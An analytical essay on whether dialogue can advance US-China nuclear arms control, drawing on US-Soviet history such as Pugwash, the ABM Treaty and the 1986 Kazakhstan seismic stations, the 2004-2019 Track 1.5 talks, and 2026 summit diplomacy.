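Xi's own statement at Shenzhen somewhat encouraged supporters of limits. He repeated that countries should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons but, as Arms Control Today observed, left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission is weak evidence of a change, because leaders leave many things out of short summit remarks. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing may have kept the precondition but replaced "deep" with a specific number, 2,000. That would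 still be progress, because a specific number would allow Washington to make a counter-offer.

*What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang 2026) called the meeting a potentially critical moment to start a three-way arms control agreement. The leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but no steps toward limits. Trump told Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limits and told Fox News that inspections would be "fine", but he also called an agreement "a very hard thing" for a president to do.

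Advocates of strength can take the Chinese offer as a sign that pressure was working, because it came after New START had expired and Washington had announced new weapons. Rust suggests another explanation, that China has less to lose from discussing its forces as it becomes more confident they would survive a first strike. The two explanations imply opposite policies, since American weapons that threatened China's second-strike capability would remove the confidence that Rust thinks makes talks easier.

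### Zhao's middle position

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three large nuclear powers with unresolved political disputes, and warns that domestic politics could prevent them from even negotiating a treaty. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) also sees little prospect of agreements soon. He proposes that each country instead bring its own policies into line with its stated objective of preventing nuclear war. This would require more than dialogue, but neither government would have to wait for a treaty.

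Zhao begins with how each side judges aggression. Chinese analysts ask whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. American strategy looks aggressive by those tests because Washington keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and tries to limit the damage an enemy could do. Americans expect any nuclear power to use its arsenal to coerce others, so they worry that Beijing would threaten to escalate if it were losing a conventional war.

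He wants both governments to assess the costs of their own policies more rigorously and stop assuming the worst about each other's intentions. He recommends clearer priorities, less unnecessary competition, and targeted steps on transparency, signalling and restraint. His recommendations include measures on no first use, missile defence, outer space and the risk that more countries in the region will acquire nuclear weapons.

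Zhao's 2024 recommendations are more detailed. Zhao says Washington should distinguish likely threats from remote ones and make its nuclear policy clearer and more consistent. Beijing should work out what reassurance it wants from the United States, recognise its rivals' legitimate concerns and strengthen its internal reviews of nuclear policy. It should also offer its neighbours assurances against conventional attack, because their fear of such an attack makes them resist a more stable nuclear relationship between China and the United States. Zhao also recommends that the two governments discuss principles of behaviour from the top down and sponsor joint studies by their experts.

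The advice on ambiguity conflicts with current American plans. Correll told reporters that a variety of launchers would create useful "ambiguity" about which weapons were in the region. Under Zhao's approach, Washington would at least explain whether it wants new tactical weapons to answer a Chinese nuclear strike or to stop a conventional invasion. Colby and Correll could reasonably object that Beijing might learn from a clear answer which attacks it could risk.

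Zhao's proposal also depends on governments finding fault with their own policies. Correll already describes the new weapons as deterrence, and Beijing already describes its arsenal as the minimum it needs, so both governments could declare their policies consistent with preventing nuclear war and change nothing. The obstacle may be greater in China. Zhao's 2024 study describes a closed system in which Xi has sidelined the traditional nuclear experts and his endorsement shields the military from outside oversight. Xi started the buildup, and a serious review of it would probably need his order.

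## What US-Soviet talks show

The United States and the Soviet Union left a fuller record of talks than any other nuclear rivals, but it is hard to interpret. Although the Soviet system was at least as closed as Xi's, its leaders twice took major steps on nuclear weapons after their scientists had spent years talking to Americans. They accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972, and let American seismologists set up instruments around a nuclear test site in 1986. But other US-Soviet talks in those decades did not prevent a huge growth in the Soviet arsenal or a war scare.

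### Why calm during talks proves little

Rivals tend to talk more when relations are good. The Christian Science Monitor's *Summits Shift From Balancing Terror to Managing Detente* observed in 1991 that American and Soviet leaders seldom met when tensions rose and met more often during détente, when relations improved in the 1970s. Calm years would therefore be likely to have many meetings even if the meetings achieved nothing.

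A made-up example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose half of all years are good and half are bad. The rivals hold talks in 80% of the good years and 20% of the bad ones. A dangerous incident happens in 10% of good years and 50% of bad ones, whether or not there are talks. Incidents then occur in 18% of the years with talks and 42% of the years without, so the talks seem to cut the danger by more than half even though they have no effect. If leaders instead meet mainly because there is trouble, with talks in 20% of good years and 80% of bad ones, incidents occur in 42% of the years with talks and 18% of the years without, and equally useless talks look harmful.

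Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, studied just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They counted any face-to-face encounter as a summit, even one of ten minutes. They then compared the number of summits each year with the number of armed conflicts in which either country was fighting. The two numbers were only weakly related during the Cold War, when 30 of the 47 years passed without a summit, but they rose and fell together afterward. In that later period, the number of summits in a year had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of American wars the year before and 0.80 with the number the year after. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars prompt leaders to meet, but that these meetings do not reduce wars.

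That result is weak evidence about nuclear rivalry, because Druckman and Wallensteen counted wars that either country fought against anyone. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, so the data would not show the effect of a meeting that made nuclear war less likely. Druckman and Wallensteen also leave open whether summits help produce arms control treaties.

Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, finds that whether leaders wanted a summit depended more on their time in office and job security than on strategic or economic concerns. If so, some summits took place because of domestic politics rather than because relations were already improving, and those summits are better evidence of what meetings achieve. But a leader who needs a diplomatic success at home may also concede more, so it is still hard to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of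 domestic politics.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Diplomatic Strategies*, Nurullayev and Ray (2018) analysed 93 Cold War crises up to the 1970s. For each crisis, they counted US diplomatic steps and military commitments, and used an existing dataset's rating of whether the outcome advanced or damaged American interests. The estimated chance of success rose from about 24% at the lowest level of military commitment to 75% at the highest, but diplomacy had no statistically significant effect.

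Advocates of strength could cite this study, but it measures American success rather than peace. A crisis that humiliated Moscow and made the next one more dangerous would count as a success. The study also counts taking no military action as a diplomatic step. Its data come mainly from press reports, which would miss secret messages. Washington may also have committed more forces where it already expected to win.

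Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, used ambassadors' arrival dates to address the inference problem. The State Department usually moves its ambassadors after about three years, so one who arrived three years ago is likely to leave this year whatever the state of relations. This allowed Malis to separate routine departures from those that politics might have caused. In data on US representation around the world from 1960 to 2014, an ambassador's departure reduced American exports to the host country and raised the risk that a militarised dispute with it would begin.

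Malis's explanation is that an ambassador usually cares more than anyone else in the US government about good relations with the country where they serve, and a temporary replacement has less influence in Washington. In Peru in the 1960s, for example, Ambassador Johnny Jones negotiated an informal arrangement that kept disputes over American fishing boats from turning violent. Malis's study is the best statistical evidence that diplomacy itself can prevent conflict. But it covers the daily work of embassies in all kinds of countries, and occasional meetings on nuclear strategy may not have the same effect. Evidence about those meetings has to come from individual cases.

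### From Pugwash to the ABM Treaty

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. By the early 1960s some of the Americans were worried about missile defences. They argued that a country facing a defence would build more warheads to overwhelm it. They also thought defences would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a defence copes better with what is left of an enemy's force after a first strike than with all of it. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so they relied on theories like these.

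The theory was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a history based on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that contacts with foreigners were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* breaks Evangelista's account of missile defence into separate claims and checks the evidence for each.

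Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings. Two Americans who saw him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Rani thinks conversation worked better than reading would have. American articles discussed missile defence in terms of American interests, but in person Americans could explain why limits would also serve the Soviet Union.

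Soviet leaders were not yet persuaded to limit missile defences when President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged Kosygin to accept limits, but Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral and offence immoral. Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defence of its own, and gave China as the reason.

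Meanwhile, the argument was getting closer to the Soviet leadership. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller study group that grew out of Pugwash. Some of the scientists had personal or institutional ties to Kosygin, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, and the commission that dealt with arms control.

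The Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to negotiate, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. Brezhnev and Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend two sites, reduced to one in 1974, and banned nationwide defences. By then Soviet officials were themselves arguing that defences were destabilising.

The last step in this account has the weakest support. Very little direct evidence survives that the scientists put their case to Soviet leaders, who could also have heard it from American officials such as McNamara. The leaders may have repeated the argument mainly to make negotiation easier. The main rival explanation is that Soviet defences were failing. If Brezhnev's technical advisers had told him that no affordable system would work, he could give up missile defence without losing much and gain the arms control agreement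 he wanted. Nixon had also persuaded the Senate in 1969, by a single vote, to fund an American system, which gave Moscow another reason to want limits on both countries' defences.

Evangelista believes that Soviet leaders were still optimistic about the technology and that none of their other motives was decisive. Rani considers the two accounts about equally likely. Her estimate implies a roughly even chance that Soviet leaders would have signed without the scientists' argument about stability. She still counts the case as a big success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems generous. She chose the case because it looked like one of the greatest successes, so a typical dialogue has probably achieved much less.

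Leaders didn't all need to accept the theory to support the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty lasted because its supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. Rani similarly concludes that the scientists gave leaders an extra reason to do something that already appealed to them. She doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, but thinks it improved relations and made later negotiations easier.

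### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists had a clearer effect in 1986, when they dealt with the practical problem of verifying a test ban. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, and Reagan had declined to join him. American opponents of a ban said the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding weapons in huge caverns, which they claimed would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Soviet officials had long distrusted American demands for inspections on their territory.

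*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in the events, describes how a private project got around this. Its Soviet organiser was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and then become his close adviser. At a conference in Copenhagen in autumn 1985, Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada.

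Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC. The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations with their Soviet colleagues. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise, and used seismometers that could record high frequencies, which help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In 1979 an array in Norway had picked up a Soviet test of only half a kiloton at high frequencies while a distant earthquake dominated the lower ones. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

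In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House, and the timing supports this, but they are judging their own work. The Senate took six more years to agree. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, and the Soviet Union no longer existed when a US moratorium became law in October 1992. The law also required negotiations on a full ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but according to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

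Gorbachev had stopped testing before the scientists agreed on the stations, so they did not persuade him to want a test ban, but they gave him a way to show that he meant it. A government that planned secret explosions at Semipalatinsk would not want American seismometers around the site, so allowing them was more credible than a promise alone. Still, three stations in one region could not rule out small tests elsewhere.

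Velikhov later used visits to settle other disputes. In 1987 he took American members of Congress and journalists to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. They saw that it was meant for early warning and was unsuited to directing interceptors. But the treaty also banned early-warning radars deep inside a country, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. In 1989 Velikhov showed an American group a laser site that a Pentagon publication had linked to a secret Soviet version of Reagan's missile shield, and they found only low-powered lasers. These visits were more than public relations exercises, since one confirmed an American complaint and the other disproved one.

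Roald Sagdeev, another of the three physicists, had led Soviet studies of how to respond to Reagan's proposed missile shield, which recommended much cheaper countermeasures and advised against building a similar system. Sagdeev and Velikhov had benefited from talks with senior American physicists, but Soviet government reviews had also found serious weaknesses in space-based defences, so it is hard to say how much the talks added.

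### Talks that did not stop the worsening

Standard estimates put the Soviet stockpile at roughly 12,000 warheads in 1970 and 30,000 in 1980, although the two governments negotiated almost continuously during that decade. The stockpile kept growing until about 1985. The 1972 limits on missile launchers left both countries free to add warheads, so the growth is evidence against badly chosen limits as well as against dialogue. The buildup might have been larger without the talks, but the Soviet figures show no obvious sign of restraint.

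*Geneva Summit 1985* dates the erosion of détente to the years from 1975 to 1979 and its collapse to the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. In June 1979, Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed a second agreement limiting long-range forces, but Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it after the invasion. American and Soviet leaders did not meet again until 1985.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that ended with a simulated nuclear attack. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and historians still argue over how seriously Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva at the time. Dialogue is supposed to reveal this kind of misreading, but Western governments learned of the Soviet alarm largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain.

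The most recent failure was the strategic stability dialogue that Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin started in June 2021. Their officials met three times. In January 2022 Russia joined the other four nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises in repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Washington ended the dialogue. Arms Control Today reports that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the 1985 statement in Shenzhen in November 2026.

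Perkovich could fairly reply that three meetings fall short of the sustained dialogue he has in mind, and that officials discussing nuclear weapons had no power to settle the future of Ukraine. The second point also applies to China, because the most likely cause of a war is Taiwan. Formal limits lasted a little longer than the dialogue. Santoro noted in 2022 that New START still regulated both countries' long-range forces after the dialogue had stopped. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

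### When talk made a difference

The successes are often attributed to three conditions: experts or negotiators who could reach the leadership, roughly equal forces, and a leader looking for a way out of the arms race. Comparing the successes with two of the failures suggests which condition mattered most.

| Episode | Link to the leader in Moscow | Balance of forces | What that leader wanted | Result |
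|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Prominent scientists and official negotiators | Roughly equal in long-range missiles | An arms control agreement | Limits on missile defences |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Gorbachev's own adviser | Roughly equal | An end to testing and a cheaper rivalry | American instruments around a test site |
| Geneva missile talks, 1981–83 | Official negotiators | Roughly equal | To stop NATO's new missiles | Soviet walkout |
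| Stability dialogue, 2021–22 | Official negotiators | Roughly equal | Control over Ukraine and a weaker NATO | Invasion |

Forces were roughly equal and the talks had some link to the leadership in all four cases, so neither condition was enough. The clearest difference between the cases is what the leader wanted. Four cases can't prove that this mattered, and historians infer what Brezhnev and Gorbachev wanted partly from what they later did. But Rani similarly thinks unofficial advice mattered in 1972 because leaders were already inclined to accept it.

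Modest agreements may not require rough parity. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, the United States had six or seven times as many warheads, which is close to its present lead over China. The two governments agreed to limit missile forces only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. If US-China talks follow the same pattern, agreements on testing or conduct would come long before agreements on numbers of weapons.

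China is still far from parity in warheads, but the gap is closing. Including retired weapons, the United States had more than 15 warheads for every Chinese one according to figures Santoro cited in 2022, and about eight according to figures for January 2026. The balance also depends on what the two sides count. The 1972 agreement counted launchers, and China already has more ICBM launchers than the United States, though many of its silos may be empty.

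Chinese experts seem to have less access to their leaders than Soviet scientists had. Velikhov could get an answer from his government over a weekend, while Xi, according to Zhao, has sidelined the traditional nuclear experts. Some Chinese scientists may influence Xi in ways outsiders can't see, as some Soviet scientists did with their leaders in the 1960s. But an American at a Track 2 meeting has no good reason to assume that their Chinese counterpart is one of them.

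Xi also does not appear to be looking for a way out of the arms race. Gorbachev inherited his, whereas Xi ordered China's buildup himself and may think it is working. Xi did not mention deep American and Russian cuts at Shenzhen, which could be an opening, but it is much less than Gorbachev's decision to stop nuclear testing.

In the 1960s American scientists had to explain to Soviet colleagues why missile defences were dangerous. Chinese experts have made that argument for years, while Washington is planning the Golden Dome missile defence system. To repeat the success of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Americans at unofficial meetings would have to persuade their own government, so their access to the White House and Congress may matter as much as Chinese participants' access to Xi.

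The 1986 project would be easier to copy. Washington has accused China of conducting small nuclear tests, but von Hippel and colleagues consider the seismic evidence ambiguous. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the accusation, according to Arms Control Today. Jointly run seismic stations around China's test site at Lop Nur and the American site in Nevada would give both governments better evidence without requiring a treaty or equal arsenals. But Xi would have to allow American instruments into Xinjiang.

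## What US-China nuclear talks have changed since 2004

When the United States began sponsoring expert talks with China about nuclear weapons in 2004, officials from the two countries had almost no contact on the subject. The American organisers wanted to learn what worried China and what it refused to discuss, and they hoped the meetings would lead to official talks. The meetings continued for fifteen years, until 2019. The Pugwash conferences had also been running for fifteen years when Brezhnev and Nixon signed the ABM Treaty.

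*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) gives the fullest account. Its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise, because neither man is a neutral judge. Santoro helped to organise the dialogue, and Gromoll, a retired State Department official, attended many rounds. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of the dialogue and also sponsored the review.

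### Fifteen years of meetings

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the first rounds of the talks, and the Pacific Forum and the Naval Postgraduate School then took over. Their Chinese partners were two think tanks, one tied to the armed forces and the other to the foreign ministry. The group usually met twice a year, once in Beijing and once in Hawaii. It included scholars, retired officials and military officers, and some who were still serving.

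Participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to drop their set speeches, and four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. Chinese participants suspected, for instance, that Americans who spoke of "strategic stability" wanted to freeze the existing distribution of power and stop China's rise. The delegations never really discussed Taiwan, but each stated its position and moved on.

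The officers who run China's land-based nuclear missiles did not attend the talks at first. From the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and later they joined the table and presented papers. Chinese participants also began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans, and they talked most freely in small groups and tabletop exercises. The Chinese participants at first vetoed any session on how a crisis might escalate, but they eventually agreed to study a nuclear crisis. Both sides found this easier to discuss when the countries involved were imaginary or were India and Pakistan.

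### What each side learned

The most useful discovery came when Chinese participants argued that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it down, because American forces depend on them and would have to back off. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might in some circumstances justify a nuclear response, which the Chinese seemed to find hard to believe. This is the clearest case in the record of the talks exposing a belief that could have turned a conventional war nuclear. Both delegations then paid more attention to how fighting in space or cyberspace might spread, but Santoro and Gromoll offer no evidence that the American warning reached Chinese commanders.

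Chinese experts also told Americans how they expected China to retaliate. They said that if American strikes, even conventional ones, began to destroy China's nuclear forces, China would have to fire back at large cities "with all it had" or risk losing the rest. This mattered to American planners who hoped to keep a nuclear war limited, though the Chinese experts had their own reason to make limited war sound impossible.

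American explanations of missile defence did little to reassure China. When the United States planned to station THAAD, a regional missile defence system, in South Korea, it offered Beijing an official technical briefing, which Beijing declined. Chinese participants in the Track 1.5 dialogue did accept a briefing. They asked detailed questions about how fast crews could switch the radar from one mode to another, and left unconvinced. "We are not idiots", one of the military participants said of American assurances that the defences were only for North Korea. The Chinese objected to what the equipment could do, and American descriptions of its purpose couldn't resolve that objection.

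Some very senior Americans were candid in return, calling mutual vulnerability an "objective fact" that no president could admit to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan.

In the early rounds of the talks, Chinese participants reluctantly conceded that American protection helped keep Japan and South Korea from building their own nuclear weapons. By 2013 they were increasingly hostile to that protection, and in 2015 they complained that it encouraged Japan to behave recklessly. The American participants could see relations getting worse several years before most of the public did, but they had no way to stop it.

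### Why Beijing refused official talks

At a summit in 2006, the two presidents committed their governments to an official nuclear dialogue, but it never took place. Chinese participants explained that Beijing did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship, as they had dominated relations between Washington and Moscow, and that it expected the Americans to press for numbers it was unwilling to reveal. One participant compared such requests to a guest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets. Others said that talks on stability made no sense when the two arsenals were so unequal.

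Later the Chinese added that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was going so well. The Americans objected strongly. The exchange shows a weakness in the argument that unofficial dialogue can lead to official talks, because a government that wants to avoid commitments can cite the unofficial meetings as proof that it is already talking.

China's conditions for joining arms control also kept changing. In 1982 it said it would take part once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. In 1988 it asked for "drastic reductions" beyond the 50%. By 1995 it also wanted both countries to give up missile defences and tactical nuclear weapons and to join a no-first-use pledge. It later settled on saying it would join "when conditions are ripe", without explaining the conditions. Since the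 Cold War, the United States has cut its arsenal by well over the 50% that China first named.

American attempts at leverage failed. Washington offered China a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review only through official channels, and Beijing turned it down. Prospects looked better in 2013, when Barack Obama met Xi at Sunnylands in California and many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. In 2016 Chinese participants reported that their military had orders to study how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their nuclear arsenals before China could negotiate. Neither the recommendations nor the study led to talks. One Chinese expert told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

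In 2018 the Chinese hosts said they were not ready to hold that autumn's meeting. China sent no missile officers to the May 2019 meeting in Hawaii, and the Chinese hosts did not commit to a Beijing round later that year. They then missed the American sponsor's March 2020 deadline to reschedule. Santoro and Gromoll date the American decision to suspend the dialogue to 2019. Beijing had made the meetings almost impossible to hold on schedule, but Washington also gave up virtually the only regular conversation the two countries had about nuclear weapons, partly because the dialogue was not official enough.

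Santoro and Gromoll call the dialogue a "mixed success". They credit it with much better mutual understanding and a circle of experts who will probably stay in touch, but it did not lead to official talks, and the participants could not agree on a way to reduce instability. Two years later, a gloomier Santoro wrote that the participants had mostly explained their governments' positions and seldom tried to solve problems, that the Chinese delegates had been much less senior from 2018, and that the dialogue had then lost much of its funding. An expert community that depends on government money and permission is likely to weaken when relations between the governments worsen.

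### The promise not to seek parity

From the early 2010s, Chinese participants sounded more confident that their forces would survive an American attack. They stressed that China did not seek nuclear parity with the United States and never would, and that American fears of a "sprint to nuclear parity" were therefore unfounded. Santoro and Gromoll singled this out as significant in their November 2020 review. Researchers revealed the first of China's new silo fields in June 2021, and China's nuclear stockpile has more than doubled since 2019.

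China has not broken the literal terms of the assurance. If its arsenal keeps growing at the average rate since 2019, it will need about 65 years to match today's American total. In IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026), Trump predicts that China could catch up within ten years, which would require adding about 308 warheads a year, more than six times its recent average. But the American participants had surely taken the assurance to mean that China's arsenal would stay small, and China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States.

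Some of the speakers may have misled their listeners on purpose, if they knew the buildup was coming. Serving missile officers attended the meetings, and if Zhang is right that the military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force, some of those officers may have known about it by 2017. The missile officers' absence in May 2019 would then look like a way of avoiding awkward questions. But Santoro and Gromoll think customs and immigration problems were a more likely reason, and they also mention American sanctions on Chinese officials. The Chinese delegations also kept warning of a buildup, which would have been unwise if they were trying to hide one.

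Ignorance among the Chinese participants explains more of the evidence. Zhao found that many Chinese nuclear experts did not foresee the buildup, and the remark that Beijing "was not listening to us" is consistent with his account of experts with little influence. The delegations could say little about the size of China's arsenal or its future plans, and some delegates may have said little because nobody had told them.

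The assurance may also have been true when the Chinese gave it. Santoro and Gromoll do not date it precisely, but Chinese experts speaking in 2011 or early 2012 were describing the policy as it stood before Xi took power in late 2012 and changed it. Most likely, civilian experts honestly described the policy they knew, and Xi replaced it without consulting them. This is a guess about a closed system, and it may be wrong about the officers even if it is right about the scholars.

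American planners could not rely on the assurance in any of these cases. The same delegations said that China might have to field a larger and more varied force if American defences improved, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. At an unofficial meeting in Beijing in autumn 2019, Chinese academics said that American reconnaissance along the coast, where China keeps strategic forces, could lead China to adjust its numbers. Santoro and Gromoll call the academics' comments on American activities near China "concerted and coordinated".

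These warnings proved more accurate than the promise, but an American analyst who had heard both by 2019 had no good way to choose between them. Everything the Chinese had said was consistent with an arsenal that stayed the same size, and little of it was strictly false when the arsenal doubled, so it couldn't do much to reassure the Americans. The silos also came to light when the experts were barely meeting, so the Americans had no regular occasion to ask their Chinese counterparts about them.

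### One official meeting and its end

China agreed to an official meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, about seventeen years after the two countries' presidents first committed to talks. China suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments have not held a second meeting, according to Arms Control Today.

Arms sales had also caused anger during the Track 1.5 years, but those meetings usually went ahead without much delay, probably because few people notice when a private seminar is postponed, whereas cancelling an official meeting punishes Washington publicly. That would make official talks, which can commit governments, easier to use as leverage. Beijing still promoted nuclear restraint internationally while refusing to discuss it with Washington. In the same month as the suspension, China's foreign ministry published policy papers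 on reducing nuclear risk, including a no-first-use initiative.

Unofficial talks had resumed in Shanghai that March, in person for the first time since the pandemic. Liu Chong, the participant whose account Sinification translated, thought earlier points of agreement were weakening and the two sides increasingly disagreed even about facts. Some Americans argued that China could not keep modernising its forces while refusing to negotiate. The Chinese answered that arms control need not mean disarmament and could begin with reducing risks. Participants agreed that new technologies could speed up a crisis and make it harder to manage, but disagreed about how those technologies would affect stability between major powers.

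Liu's account weakens Santoro and Gromoll's strongest claim for the earlier dialogue, that it left the two sides understanding each other much better. The American scholar in Shanghai who would accept retaliation by only a few warheads was retreating from what Americans had earlier called an objective fact. The scholar had reason to reconsider, because China's arsenal was much larger than the one those earlier Americans had in mind. The two sides had taken years to build their understanding, but it depended on nuclear forces that were changing, and nobody had kept it up to date. However, this is only Liu's account, and he had reason to favor his own country's position.

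### The contacts of 2026

Meetings became more frequent in 2026, though most were unofficial or unannounced. The nuclear security group that met near Beijing in July discussed new reactor types and next year's review of the convention on protecting nuclear material. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts are therefore continuing cooperation that governments used to carry out themselves, which is useful but little sign of progress.

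On 9 and 10 November, NTI took former American officials to Beijing for a third dialogue on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country searches its own nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Grandview Institution, Zhu's think tank, was one of the partners. The participants worked on principles for the reviews and compared views on the risks that AI might add. Such reviews suit two governments that distrust each other, because each could examine its own systems without showing the other anything. But without seeing the other's review, neither could be sure it had been done properly. The participants spoke only for themselves and were still looking for ways to interest their governments.

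Official contact centred on American officials' accusation that China carried out a nuclear explosion with a force of 10 tons of TNT in June 2020, in breach of the 1996 test ban treaty. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been "quietly holding talks" with China about the accusation and China's growing arsenal (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). According to a summary of the Journal's report in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), the officials had talked on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, where the Americans asked China to respond to the accusation.

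The alleged explosion would have been one-fiftieth the size of the half-kiloton Soviet test that an array in Norway detected in 1979, which helps to explain why experts disagree on whether it happened. Better monitoring would help with future cases, and on 1 May the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty (the P5) discuss ways to detect tests of any size. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the proposal then met difficulties. Officials of the five countries met privately in New York in the week of 5 October. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, publicly repeated the accusation against China in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

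Yeaw also argued that the treaty's monitoring system can't verify a complete ban on explosions. This limitation is a reason to want the talks Washington had proposed in May, but raising it alongside a public accusation of cheating gave China little incentive to join.

The same week, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported for CNN, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit some of its nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) adds that, according to CNN's source, China had raised the idea first and the discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. On 9 October, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal.

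It is fairly certain only that the two governments reached no agreement. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that Reuters could not confirm the story and that CNN itself described the contacts as preliminary. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, cites an American official who said that Trump and Xi had not discussed site visits in September. According to the Arms Control Association, Chinese officials denied only that China had proposed the visits, which leaves open whether the subject came up.

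Site visits would go further than anything in the Track 1.5 record, where Chinese delegates resisted even giving numbers. But visits might not reveal much. In March 2026, China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing. A tour of a working laboratory or the Lop Nur test site would reveal more.

The P5 meeting in New York produced no public result. The group has held informal discussions since 2010, but infrequently and never among heads of state. Its main value to Washington and Beijing in 2026 may have been that it let them talk without announcing a dialogue that one of them might later want to suspend. Most of their working-level nuclear contacts took place around such gatherings.

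### What the presidents agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May, both governments endorsed the aim of "constructive strategic stability", but Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit*, found few concrete results beyond the phrase. China's account of Xi's state visit in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), begins with an agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The others include tariffs, Iran's nuclear programme, AI and two giant pandas for Atlanta, but none of the eight items concerns either country's own nuclear forces.

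Chinese officials evidently use "strategic stability" in the broad sense. Speaking in Shenzhen in November, Xi linked the new relationship to "peaceful coexistence, overall stability and balanced development", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The White House used different words in the title of its summary of the September visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

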